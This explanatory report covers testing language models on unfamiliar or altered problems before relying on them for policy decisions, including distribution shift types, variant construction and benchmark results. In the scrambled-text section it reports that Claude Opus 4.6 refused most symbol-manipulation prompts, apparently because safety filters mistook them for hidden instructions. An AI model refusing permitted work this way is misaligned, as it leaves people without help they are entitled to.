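# Testing how language models reason on unfamiliar problems before relying on them for high-stakes decisions

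## What distribution shift is and why it matters for decision support

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to train or test a model and the cases it is later used on. Statisticians have long been concerned with it, and it now bears on whether an official or an executive can rely on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, for a decision with serious consequences. Such models score very well on many published tests, but the questions that decision-makers bring to them seldom look like test questions.

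In a textbook exercise, insulating a house costs 5,000 euros and cuts its heating bill by 400 euros a year, and the student must work out how many years the work takes to pay for itself. One division gives 12.5 years. A ministry deciding whether to extend an insulation scheme may face the same question in a forty-page file. One contractor quotes prices with tax and another without. The savings are given in kilowatt-hours, in an annex, next to a price table from two winters ago. Several pages recount the history of the scheme. One region sent no figures, and in the covering note an official asks only whether the scheme is worth continuing. The division is the same, but someone must first work out that it is needed and notice that one region's figures are missing.

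In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a controlled version of this contrast from competition mathematics. One of their problems, from the 2025 AIME (an American contest for strong secondary-school students), is to count the triples of positive whole numbers, none above 3⁶, whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷. In one rewrite, the numbers become the output of components in an energy system, and the two powers appear as 729 and 2,187. A harder rewrite makes the numbers the step counts of three drones and hides both powers. It describes the ceiling only as a power of 3, with 250 steps inside it and 2,000 outside. The ceiling must be 729, the only power of 3 between 250 and 2,000.

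OpenAI's GPT-5, a model of August 2025, solved 90% of the AIME 2025 problems in their original form, 80% as stories and 66.7% with hidden conditions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.7% to 73.3% to 53.3% across the same three versions. These are single attempts at 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and stronger models have appeared since. The rewriting is also open to some dispute. In the drone version, the step counts must stay "below" the ceiling, so a strict reader would exclude 729, which the original allows, and get a different count. When DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B failed rewrites of problems they had solved in the original form, calculation was a minor cause. Roughly 80% of the failures lay in turning the story into mathematics, which is also most of the work in the ministry's file.

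### Language models, reasoning and benchmarks

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. Developers first adjust the model's internal numerical settings until it predicts well how passages continue, then train it further to give useful or correct replies. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before it gives its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits this technique with large gains in mathematics, coding and science, though each answer takes more computing power. A benchmark is a standard test with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method, which people use to compare systems.

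Reasoning means reaching an answer through several dependent steps. The word describes observable performance and implies nothing about what happens inside the model. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) leaves open whether language models reason in anything like the human way, and notes that researchers typically judge the ability from outputs on carefully designed tasks. Reading the chain of thought does not settle the question, because it can be fluent and consistent yet have no causal connection to the final answer, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*. An official can therefore check a chain of thought for mistakes, but should not treat it as a record of how the model arrived at its recommendation.

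### Three kinds of shift

Write x for what goes into the model, meaning the question and its supporting material, and y for the right answer. P(x, y) is then the frequency with which each pairing of the two occurs. There is a distribution shift between test and use when

P_test(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y).

Many definitions of distribution shift, including the one in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), compare training data with test data. The definition in *Shift Happens* (2021) covers any change in the joint distribution between two processes that generate data, so it also applies to differences between test data and the data a model receives in use. This second comparison is the practical one for someone choosing a model, because they can see the test results.

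The joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y can be factored as P(x)·P(y | x) or as P(y)·P(x | y), and a shift can change any of these factors.

Sometimes the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but the right answer to any given input stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of rising wages, which slowly make an old rule for judging borrowers by income less reliable. But if prices rise along with wages, an income of 30,000 euros no longer means what it used to, so the right answer for an unchanged application also changes and the shift is not purely covariate.

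The frequency of outcomes, P(y), can also change while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(x | y), stays the same. This is called label shift, or prior probability shift. In a recession, for example, more borrowers may default even though the typical profiles of defaulters and reliable payers haven't changed. *Shift Happens* describes a way to correct for this. Suppose a model correctly put an applicant's risk of default at 20% when 5% of all borrowers defaulted, and the general rate then doubles to 10%. Bayes' theorem multiplies the probability of each outcome by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then divides by the total. Default gets 0.20 × (10/5) = 0.40 and repayment gets 0.80 × (90/95) ≈ 0.76, so the applicant's risk becomes 0.40/1.16, or about 35%. The correction requires a reasonable estimate of the new default rate but no new model.

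The third possibility is concept shift, in which the right answer for the same input changes, so P(y | x) changes. For example, if a bank changes its loan policy overnight, an application that should have been approved on Monday might have to be refused on Tuesday. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that new knowledge can have the same effect when it changes the definition of a category. Simple rescaling doesn't help, because nobody knows in advance how the relation between input and answer will change.

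The three kinds can overlap. If the application file is always enough to tell whether a borrower will repay, a rise in defaults changes P(x) and P(y) but not P(y | x), which satisfies the definitions of both covariate and label shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes this overlap by requiring that P(x | y) also change under covariate shift. In practice, it is more useful to ask only whether the right answer for the same file has changed or just the files have.

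That question gets harder when something relevant never reaches the model. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) deals with variables that a model cannot capture directly from text, partly because turning text into numbers loses information. Facts that nobody wrote down cause similar trouble. Let z be such a fact, say a promise the minister has made to a coalition partner. Then

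P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z | x), summed over the possible values of z.

The best answer to an identical file changes when such promises become more or less common, even if the sound decision in each situation stays the same. This looks like concept shift to anyone who sees only the file.

### What counts as unfamiliar

Users of a language model usually cannot compare its training data with their own cases, as a bank can compare this year's applications with the records it used to build a scoring model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) scored major developers on disclosure and found that the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. Part of that fall may be due to the new indicators and companies added in the 2025 edition. *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analysing language models,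 starts from the observation that training data are often either inaccessible or too large to explore, so even full disclosure would not remove the difficulty.

A tester may believe that a set of questions is new when the model's first stage of training included the same or similar questions. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) observes that a fall in accuracy then reflects the test's distance from everything in the model's training, not just from the data the tester knows about. A good score is ambiguous for the same reason, since it may reflect similar questions in the training data rather than an ability to handle new ones.

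One way to know what is unfamiliar to a model is to control its training entirely. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-4 that should contain no typing errors, and inserted one error into each word of a chosen share of the text. A model trained from scratch on the clean stories has seen almost no typos, so the experimenters know how unfamiliar the altered text is and can vary the amount. But no ministry would use a model trained only on children's stories to support its decisions. Another way is to test a model on material published after its training data end. That works only until newer models have trained on the material, and a recent question can still be of a familiar type. A tester can also take a problem that the model solves, alter it in a known way and check whether the model still solves it. This requires no access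 to the training data, so it is the approach open to most organisations. With a commercial model, testers using any of these methods can only infer that a problem is unfamiliar, and that inference is weaker where there may be contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data.

How far an input differs from the training data matters, as well as whether it differs at all. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), broad training makes language models somewhat resilient to mild changes in input, but their performance can drop abruptly when the input is in another language or uses highly specialised jargon. A change of culture can matter as much as a change of language. Bengio and colleagues cite an evaluation in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. They do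 not name the models, and newer ones may do better, but an Ethiopian ministry has reason to run its own test before relying on a score from an American benchmark.

It helps to sort changes to a multi-step problem by what they leave intact. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) do this for arithmetic in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*. Changing the numbers leaves the method intact, adding irrelevant facts leaves the entire calculation intact, and inverting the question makes a former result the starting point. Song and colleagues add changes to the order, framing and length of the information. Outside arithmetic, missing information and outdated facts matter at least as much. The insulation exercise can illustrate all of these changes.

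| Change | Example | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and layout | The same facts in a letter, with the cost in a footnote | None: 12.5 years |
| Numbers and names | A boiler that costs 6,000 euros and saves 300 a year | A new figure, 20 years, by the same division |
| Irrelevant information | Two pages on the history of the scheme | None |
| Missing information | Savings in kilowatt-hours, with no energy price | No single figure without an assumption about the price |
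| Length | Fourteen regions, whose totals must fit under one budget ceiling | The same division, followed by many dependent steps |
| Required method | Energy prices, and so the savings, rise by 3% a year | Payback in the eleventh year instead of the thirteenth; plain division fails |
| Facts changed since training | The state has abolished a grant of 1,000 euros per house | 12.5 years, where the old rules gave 10 |

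The abolished grant is a concept shift because the right answer can change while the question's wording stays the same. The other rows mainly change the inputs, but some of these changes are more dangerous than others. Anyone who checks for a missing price will notice it. The 3% rise adds only a few words, and a model that overlooks them still produces 12.5, which looks plausible. In a longer problem, later steps build on earlier ones, so an error in the second region can make the budget total wrong even if every step after it is sound.

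### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose a model gets 95% of routine cases right and 60% of unfamiliar ones. These are invented figures, but the arithmetic holds for any pair. If u is the share of unfamiliar cases, then

average accuracy = 0.95 × (1 − u) + 0.60 × u.

The model's average accuracy is 88% when one case in five is unfamiliar and 77.5% when one in two is, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Its score on a benchmark of only routine cases would be 95%, which is correct for those cases but doesn't tell the ministry how accurate the model will be on its actual mix of work. The errors are also concentrated in the unfamiliar cases. When these are a fifth of the work, they produce 8 of the 12 errors in every hundred answers.

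The share of unfamiliar cases can change which model is more accurate overall. A second model that is right on 90% of routine cases and 80% of unfamiliar ones would score lower than the first on a routine benchmark. If one case in five is unfamiliar, the two models tie at 88%. If half are unfamiliar, the second model leads by 85% to 77.5%. An organisation choosing between them has to estimate its own share of unfamiliar cases, u, and few published scores will help with that.

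Accuracy also differs from reliability, which covers how consistently a system works, how well it withstands changed conditions, and how predictable and severe its failures are. Suppose two models are both right 88% of the time. One fails almost exclusively on files with missing figures, so staff can keep those files away from it. The other unpredictably changes its answer when someone repeats a question, so staff would have to check everything.

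### Decision support as a hard case

In decision support, a model supplies analysis, forecasts or recommendations, and a person or body makes the decision. Keeping a person in charge can be a safeguard, but people tend to accept fluent, confident output without enough scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a person and a model perform together. More broadly, they judged from evidence published before December 2025 that existing techniques could reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

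Many such decisions happen only once. P_use describes a population of cases. An insurer with 100,000 claims has such a population, but a government deciding whether to close a border during an epidemic has a single case. Before a test score can be applied to that case, someone must judge which other cases resemble it. Two careful analysts may choose different cases and arrive at different estimates of the same model's accuracy.

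The right answer may also stay unknown. A ministry that extends its insulation scheme never sees what would have happened had the scheme lapsed. A bank that refuses a loan does not learn whether the applicant would have repaid, so its records include repayment outcomes only for the loans it granted. Much of the evidence on reasoning comes from mathematics, partly because mathematics has answer keys. Bengio and colleagues found experts divided on whether the gains carry over to fields without them.

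Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If a health ministry asks a model each week whether an outbreak has begun, a false alarm may lead to some overtime and a little lost credibility, while a missed outbreak may lead to deaths. Accuracy gives both errors the same weight. If outbreaks begin in one week out of a hundred, a model that never raises the alarm is right 99% of the time.

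## Testing with reworded problems, changed numbers and irrelevant details

Most organisations can test a model on altered versions of problems with known answers. The mildest alterations produce method-preserving variants, which can still be solved by the original method. For example, a variant might reword the problem, change its numbers or add an irrelevant sentence. The drop is the model's accuracy on the originals minus its accuracy on the variants, in percentage points. A model that solves 90 of 100 originals and 80 of the 100 variants has a drop of 10 points.

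A drop in accuracy counts against the model only if the variant is the same problem as the original. Such variants are harder to write than they seem, and much of the drop in this field's best-known result may come from variants that were not the same problem.

### Building a variant

A closed file is a good starting point if someone has worked out the answer and others have accepted it. Testers remove the confidential details, write down the steps of the solution and run the model on this original several times, because its answer can vary between runs. Then they create variants that each change one thing. If a variant has new numbers, a new layout and an extra paragraph, testers can't tell which change caused a wrong answer. Combined changes are worth testing later, since real files combine them.

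Suppose a ministry has 6 million euros for home insulation. Running the scheme costs 600,000 euros, and each house receives a grant of 4,500 euros. How many houses can the ministry help? Subtracting the running costs leaves 5.4 million euros, enough for 1,200 houses. A tester writes four variants of this problem and an answer key for each.

| Intended change | What the model reads | Key | Is the key right? |
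|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and layout | An email with the budget and the grant; the running costs are in a footnote | 1,200 | Yes |
| Numbers | A budget of 8 million, running costs of 500,000, a grant of 5,000 | 1,500 | Yes |
| Irrelevant detail | "The previous scheme closed in 2023 with every bill paid. It cost 900,000 euros to run." | 1,200 | Yes |
| Irrelevant detail | "The ministry has promised 900,000 euros to houses damaged in last winter's floods." | 1,200 | Not necessarily |

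The sentence about the floods reads like background, as the tester intended, but it can change the answer. If the promised money comes out of the 6 million, only 4.5 million is left for grants and the answer is 1,000 houses. If it comes from a disaster fund, the answer is still 1,200. A model that answers "1,000" or asks where the money comes from has read the file carefully, but is marked wrong under the answer key. Both added sentences contain the figure 900,000, so the number itself does not cause the ambiguity. The tester can fix the variant by stating that another ministry will pay. The tester could instead state that the money comes out of the 6 million and change the key to 1,000, but the problem would then need an extra subtraction and no longer preserve the method.

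People who did not write the variant are the most likely to catch such a fault. Two of them should solve it without seeing the original or the key, because someone who knows the expected answer tends to interpret the text to fit it. If they disagree with the key or with each other, the variant needs to be fixed or discarded. A third person can then compare the variant with the original and judge whether a sensible colleague would want to ask a question before answering. Recording how many variants fail these checks is useful because a high failure rate suggests that the ones that passed may also have faults.

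### Four ways of producing variants

Variants written by hand by someone who knows the work are the most natural, but there are never many of them, and they reflect the writer's habits. For example, a writer who likes to hide figures in footnotes will do so in many of the variants.

A template can produce many versions of the same problem. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic problems, and replaced the names and numbers with slots. They set conditions on the slots, such as requiring a division to give a whole number, and generated 50 versions of each question, 5,000 in all. They checked ten versions of each template by hand and reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. Simple checks like these matter because a mistake in a template carries into all 50 versions.

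Templates also make it easy to add a clause, and people can misjudge what it does. In one question, a phone call costs 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, so an hour costs 31 dollars. A harder version lowers the price to 30 cents a minute after 25 minutes, so an hour costs 24 dollars. *LPDS* (2026), which reuses these templates with longer lists of names and objects, describes the sentences added in the harder versions as irrelevant, but this one changes the bill. Anyone who scored the harder version as a distraction test would be measuring the effect of extra calculation instead.

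Deterministic variants come from a fixed rule, such as writing every word backwards. A program can apply the rule to any text and then undo it, which proves that no information was lost. No other method guarantees this, but the resulting text is often unlike anything a colleague would send.

A language model can write variants quickly and in natural prose, but it can also change a problem's meaning without anyone noticing, as the tester did with the floods. In the two largest recent attempts to use models this way, researchers threw out most of the variants, at least on GSM8K-style problems.

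### Changed numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, most of them small by today's standards. Changing the names in a problem affected scores less than changing the numbers, and changing both affected them most. For 21 of the models, the score on the original 100 questions was on the high side of the range of scores on the new versions, which is consistent with some of the originals having leaked into training data. Scores also varied between sets of 100 new versions. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored about 15 points higher on its best set than on its worst, though scores on sets of that size differ by several points through chance alone. The drop from changing names and numbers was already negligible for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

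In 2026 Barker and colleagues tested newer models on problems with changed numbers, using a method that needs no hand-made templates. A language model, GPT-OSS 120B, takes a question and its answer and writes the solution as a formula. Code checks that the formula gives the original answer for the original numbers. The model then lists which quantities can change and within what limits, and proposes new values. Code uses these values to compute the new answer. Finally, the model identifies the exact words that must change, and code replaces only those words.

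In one example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 48 + 48/2 = 72. The new version has 30 friends and "a fifth as many", so the answer is 30 + 30/5 = 36. A careless rewrite would have her selling 5 clips in May, which uses the right number but turns a proportion into a fixed amount. Repeated quantities cause similar errors. If a problem mentions twice that each chair seats two people, changing only one mention makes the problem contradict itself.

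The process used only the 1,885 of 2,000 GSM8K questions that GPT-OSS had solved, and 732 variants, or 39%, remained after all the checks. GPT-OSS answered 87.8% of these variants correctly, DeepSeek-R1 (70B) 80.6% and Google's Gemma4 (31B) 74.2%. Barker and colleagues measured each drop from 100%, which gives drops of 12, 19 and 26 points. The same procedure gave drops of 0 to 3.4 points on MAWPS and MultiArith, two collections of shorter and more regular problems.

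The large GSM8K figures need correcting for Gemma4 and DeepSeek-R1. The starting point of 100% is correct only for GPT-OSS, because the questions were chosen from those it had solved. Gemma4 had solved 1,627 of the 2,000 originals, so it had solved at most 1,627 of the 1,885 (86%). If the 732 surviving questions are typical of the 1,885, its drop is at most about 12 points. For DeepSeek-R1, which had solved 1,659 of the originals, the same calculation gives a drop of at most about 7 points. The surviving questions may be easier than average, since awkward wording was a common reason for discarding a question. If so, the true drops lie somewhere between these figures and the published ones.

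Even the 12 points for GPT-OSS may be somewhat too high. It had solved each original once, and a model that scores 94% on a set would probably miss a few of the questions it got right if it were asked them again. Barker and colleagues also note that they checked validity mostly automatically, and that some apparent errors may be long answers that were cut off or that their software could not read. A tester can avoid most of these problems by running the originals and variants several times each, on the same day and with the same settings.

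### Irrelevant details

*GSM-Symbolic* became famous for its results on problems with irrelevant clauses added. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The kiwis' size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

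Every model in the 2024 experiment did worse on questions with an irrelevant clause added. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65%. GPT-4o, which had handled new names and numbers very well, fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Seeing eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause did little to help several models, although some of the weaker ones improved considerably. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data, where a word like "smaller" next to a number often calls for subtraction, so the models subtracted.

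People usually mention a figure because it matters, so a model that uses an irrelevant detail may be making a reasonable guess about why the detail is there. If an official writes that a scheme received 200 applications, 40 of them incomplete, and asks how many the ministry should expect to process, many colleagues would make the same guess and answer 160.

Researchers tried to distinguish between these explanations in a March 2026 replication. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so the replicators had to make their own. They took 1,000 *GSM-Symbolic* questions, ten from each template, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 add one irrelevant but plausible numerical statement, or distractor, to each. Removing malformed questions left 945. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then classified the distractors as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant.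 It put only 117 (12.4%) in the first category, even though the replicators had instructed Claude to avoid ambiguity.

The discarded distractors show how easily a detail meant to be irrelevant can affect the answer. One said that three of a basketball player's shots had later been reclassified as two-pointers, which plausibly changes his total. Another gave a second weight, from last season, for the same bags. One distractor that passed said that four of the boys in a group were siblings of some of the girls, which doesn't change any of the counts.

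The replicators tested Claude Opus 4.6, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original experiment came out. On the full set of 945 questions, the drops were almost the same as in 2024. On the 117 audited questions, which excluded the doubtful ones, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. Progress since 2024 cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o lost 32 points in the original experiment but at most 2 on the audited questions.

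That is strong evidence against reading the 2024 figures as a measure of poor reasoning, but it does not settle the matter. Nobody outside Apple can say how many of the original distractors would have passed the audit, and distractors written by a model may differ from them in ways that matter. The audit was itself shaky. Claude also sorted the distractors and kept about 36% of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5. The agreement between the two was poor, with a kappa of 0.32, where

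kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the figure refers to the simple choice between keeping and discarding, the two models agreed on about 73% of the distractors, compared with about 61% expected by chance. Reassuringly, the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either model's selection, but 117 questions are too few to reveal a drop of two or three points. Letting language models decide which details a language model should be able to ignore is also somewhat circular, because they may have kept the distractors that models find easy. Having two people solve each question blind would have been a better check.

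A later experiment suggests the opposite, at least for an older model. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, also had to rebuild the missing questions. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and a person picked one that left the answer unchanged but was plausible enough to distract. They also wrote a control version of each question, adding a neutral sentence of about the same length with the same numbers, just as both of the ministry's added sentences use 900,000 euros. Some of the distractors still led to errors by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024, and Qu and Gomes analysed 346 pairs in which it solved the neutral version but failed the distracting one.

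They also looked inside the model, which has 80 layers of calculation. They copied its internal state for the neutral question into its work on the distracting one. This restored the right answer when done in the first 22 layers, but hardly ever by layer 36. In separate tests, the problem's numbers did not reach the place where the answer forms until layer 40. They infer that the distractor disrupts the choice of operations, and that reading and arithmetic are mostly sound. This fits the kiwi problem, where both models did the subtraction correctly but no subtraction was needed.

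The 346 pairs come from only 25 of the 100 templates, perhaps because a few clauses are hard to ignore or because a few are ambiguous. Choosing clauses that distract models probably favours ambiguous ones, and Qu and Gomes checked only a random sample of the finished questions by hand. On balance, current evidence suggests that the strongest models cope well with a truly irrelevant sentence in a school problem, while some older or smaller models do not.

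For a ministry, ambiguous details deserve more attention than irrelevant ones, because its files contain many of them. A tester can keep the sentence about the floods as a separate test, with an answer key that accepts a reply if it gives both figures, states an assumption or asks for clarification. The scoring method has to allow for such replies. The replication, like the original, took the last number in each reply as the answer, so it would have marked a model wrong for answering 190 and then adding that 185 would be right if the small kiwis did not count.

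### Scrambled text

Scrambling a problem reversibly avoids the dispute over what a sentence implies, because the original text can always be recovered. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, applied 13 such transformations to the 2024 and 2025 AIME competition problems. Some change words, for instance by putting "not not" before numbers and adjectives or defining "most" to mean "least". Some interleave two problems by line, word or letter, and the model is told to solve only one. Others reverse the order of the sentences, the words or the letters within each word. Four write the text into a grid, for example around the edge of a rectangle or back and forth in a snake pattern.

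For every transformation except double negation, which needs no decoding rule, the model receives the rule in plain English and instructions to restore the problem before solving it. Golikov and colleagues wrote programs to confirm that each rule could be undone. They describe the decoding as trivial for a person with pen and paper, though they did not test it on people.

They tested eight models. Averaged over the 13 transformations, accuracy fell by 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the models with openly available weights, it fell by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nvidia's small Nemotron-7B. These figures are probably relative to each model's original accuracy, because the largest single loss was 100%, and a model can only lose 100 percentage points if it starts with a perfect score.

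All the models handled word replacements fairly well, but the open models did badly once a transformation broke words into letters. Language models process text in chunks, called tokens, that often span several letters, and scattering the letters breaks up the usual chunks. Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved no problems when the letters of two problems alternated. Direction also affected Gemini, a strong model, which scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text snaked along the rows and 65% when it snaked up and down the columns.

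Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, almost as much as Nemotron-7B, but mainly because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect, but did not confirm, that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to hide forbidden instructions.

A single accuracy figure hides the difference between refusing and being wrong. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 files, gets 48 right and refuses the rest, while another answers all 100 and also gets 48 right. Since

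accuracy = share of files answered × accuracy on the files answered,

the first scores 0.50 × 0.96 = 48% and the second 1.00 × 0.48 = 48%. But the first has put 2 wrong answers in front of officials and the second has put 52. A refusal is visible, and a person can take over the file. It still costs time, and it can be serious if an answer is needed within the hour. Nor does high accuracy on the answered files prove much by itself, because a model may refuse exactly the difficult ones. A test report should therefore count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

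Unfinished answers are also worth counting separately. Golikov and colleagues stopped each model after 32,000 tokens and scored any unfinished answer as a failure. On the text around the rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved nothing, so it often produced a long answer without managing to restore the text. A higher limit might turn some of these failures into correct answers, but it would not help with refusals.

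These results may not apply well to ordinary work, where text is rarely arranged in a spiral. The test requires a model to restore the text and then solve the problem, so a model that fails to restore the text may still reason well about a clean copy. To find out which ability failed, a tester can ask the model to return only the decoded text, then score the solutions only where the decoding was right. Some of the transformations do resemble problems found in everyday documents. A bad scan of a two-column report can interleave its lines, and a printed email thread often runs backwards. An organisation that handles such documents should test on its own bad scans, which will be less extreme than the benchmark and more relevant. Golikov and colleagues leave open whether the results extend beyond competition mathematics.

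### Several problems in one prompt

Golikov and colleagues also ran a test without scrambling. They put several unrelated competition problems into one prompt, asked for solutions to all of them and scored only the last. All five open models, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that last problem than when it was given alone. The proprietary models held up better, but the cost of running them limited the comparison to one problem against four.

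They suggest that a model's earlier working interferes with its later working. Attention measures how much each part of the text feeds into the next word. In the open models they could examine, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers went to the earlier problems while the model was solving the last one. This shows that the earlier text still had some influence, but not that it caused the errors. Some of the answers had also reached the 128,000-token length limit.

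Whatever the explanation, an analyst who pastes fourteen regional budgets into one prompt is using the model differently from a tester who gave it one region at a time, so the test score may not apply to the analyst's results. The tester should either use the same batch size as the analyst or recommend one region per prompt. Varying the order of the regions also helps, because errors on a hard region that always comes last could be mistaken for an effect of its position.

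### "Probably", "might" and "must"

Policy advice depends on words like "probably" that express a degree of certainty. If a bill will probably pass and a contractor will probably finish on time, it does not follow that both will probably happen. When each has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance of both is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%.

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) used templates to build 14,320 short prompts around words such as "might" and "probably". In a typical prompt, Savir is probably going to be at the party, and the question is whether it is true that he might be there. The prompts cover thirteen patterns of inference, ten of them valid. The three invalid patterns go from "might" to "probably", from "probably" to "certain", and from two separate "probablys" to a joint one. Within each pattern, the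 wording of the question, the names and the activities vary while the logic stays the same.

Some models answer "yes" to nearly everything and others "no", and ordinary accuracy can hide this. Hasan and colleagues therefore compute a model's accuracy separately on questions where "yes" is correct and on questions where "no" is correct, and report the lower of the two. They call it the competence floor:

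floor = min(accuracy when "yes" is correct, accuracy when "no" is correct).

A model that always says "yes" scores 0, and random guessing scores about 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5. Gemma4 31B had the highest floor at 0.675, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.642 and Claude Opus 4.7 0.570.

Negated questions caused much of the difficulty for the strongest models. When the question was phrased positively, Gemma4 31B accepted 98% of the valid inferences and rejected 98% of the invalid ones, and the figures for Opus 4.7 were 89% and 87%. Sonnet 4.6 accepted 99% of the valid ones but rejected only 65% of the invalid ones. Negation was not the main problem for the weaker models. Even without negated questions, only 10 of the 29 had a floor above chance.

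Some of the negated questions have the same weakness as the sentence about the floods. Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time when the question began "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid", but 17.5% of the time when it began "Is it not correct" or "Is it not valid". The two forms are logically the same, but in everyday English "Is it not correct that the bill will pass?" invites the listener to agree, and a person might well say "yes" and mean that the bill will pass. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this reading but have no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows how many officials would fail the same questions.

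Rewording can make models less likely to reject the inference that two things are probably both true because each is probably true. When the prompt said that two people would each probably attend a party and asked whether both probably would, Sonnet 4.6 correctly rejected the inference 96% of the time. When the prompt said that one person would probably attend an event and would probably give a presentation there, Sonnet 4.6 rejected it 56% of the time, and Qwen3 14B's rate fell from 100% to 4%. The logic is the same, which makes the drop hard to excuse. But someone who gives a presentation at an event has presumably attended it, so the two facts are no longer independent and the conclusion is less clearly wrong. A ministry could run a cleaner test with two events that have little to do with each other, such as the bill and the contractor.

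The names in the prompts made little difference to most models, but one exception again shows why refusals should be reported separately. DeepSeek-R1 7B was far less accurate on prompts with Japanese names than on prompts with Indian ones. The difference came mainly from how often it gave no usable answer, which ranged from 46% with Indian names to 87% with Japanese ones. Among the questions it did answer, its accuracy stayed between 51% and 57% for all nationalities.

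Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it and scored only the first word of the answer. Their figures therefore describe quick replies in English, and a model that reasons before it answers may do much better. A ministry that lets its model reason at length should let it do so in the test too. A ministry that uses quick replies to sort incoming memos has more reason to worry, but it can at least phrase its questions positively, asking "Is it probable that both will happen?" instead of "Does it not follow that both will happen?" Across all 29 models, only 29% of answers to negated questions in the second form were correct.

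## Testing with problems that need a new method or a longer solution

A new-method variant looks like the original problem but needs a different solution. Suppose the ministry still has 6 million euros for the insulation scheme and still pays 4,500 euros per house, but running the scheme now costs 10% of the grants it pays instead of a fixed 600,000 euros. Each house then costs 4,500 + 450 = 4,950 euros, so the budget covers 1,212 houses. Taking 10% off the budget first would leave 5.4 million euros, enough for only 1,200 houses, which was the right answer under the old rule.

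A model that answers 1,200 may have reused a familiar calculation without adjusting for the change, or it may do poorly on this type of percentage problem in general. On a longer problem, it may be able to use the right method but reach its output limit, or lack a tool that it would have in everyday use. All of these problems lower the score, but they need different remedies.

### Telling the causes apart

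To separate difficulty from the pull of a familiar method, a tester can add a matched problem that needs the same new step but doesn't resemble the original. For example, a hotel bill of 4,950 euros includes a service charge of 10% of the room price, and the model must find the room price. Writing A for accuracy,

A_original − A_variant = (A_original − A_matched) + (A_matched − A_variant).

The first bracket estimates the effect of difficulty, and the second estimates the effect of the resemblance. If a model solves 95% of the originals, 85% of the matched problems and 70% of the variants, difficulty accounts for 10 of the 25 points and the resemblance for 15. The accuracy of this split depends on the matched problems being about as hard as the variants, so people should solve both sets to check.

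Human results can also show whether one test is harder than another. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one. Human contestants did better in 2025, which suggests that the 2025 questions were not harder. It is more likely that some of the 2024 questions had leaked into the models' training data.

A fair comparison also gives each model the same number of tokens, so a model that writes short answers can make several attempts while a reasoning model makes one. Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning and ordinary versions of the same models this way, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the ordinary versions did about as well as the reasoning versions. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being right and attempts are independent, the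 chance that at least one of five is right is 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, or about 83%. But an official with five different answers and no answer key gains little from knowing that one of them is probably right, so a test report also needs to include the accuracy of single attempts.

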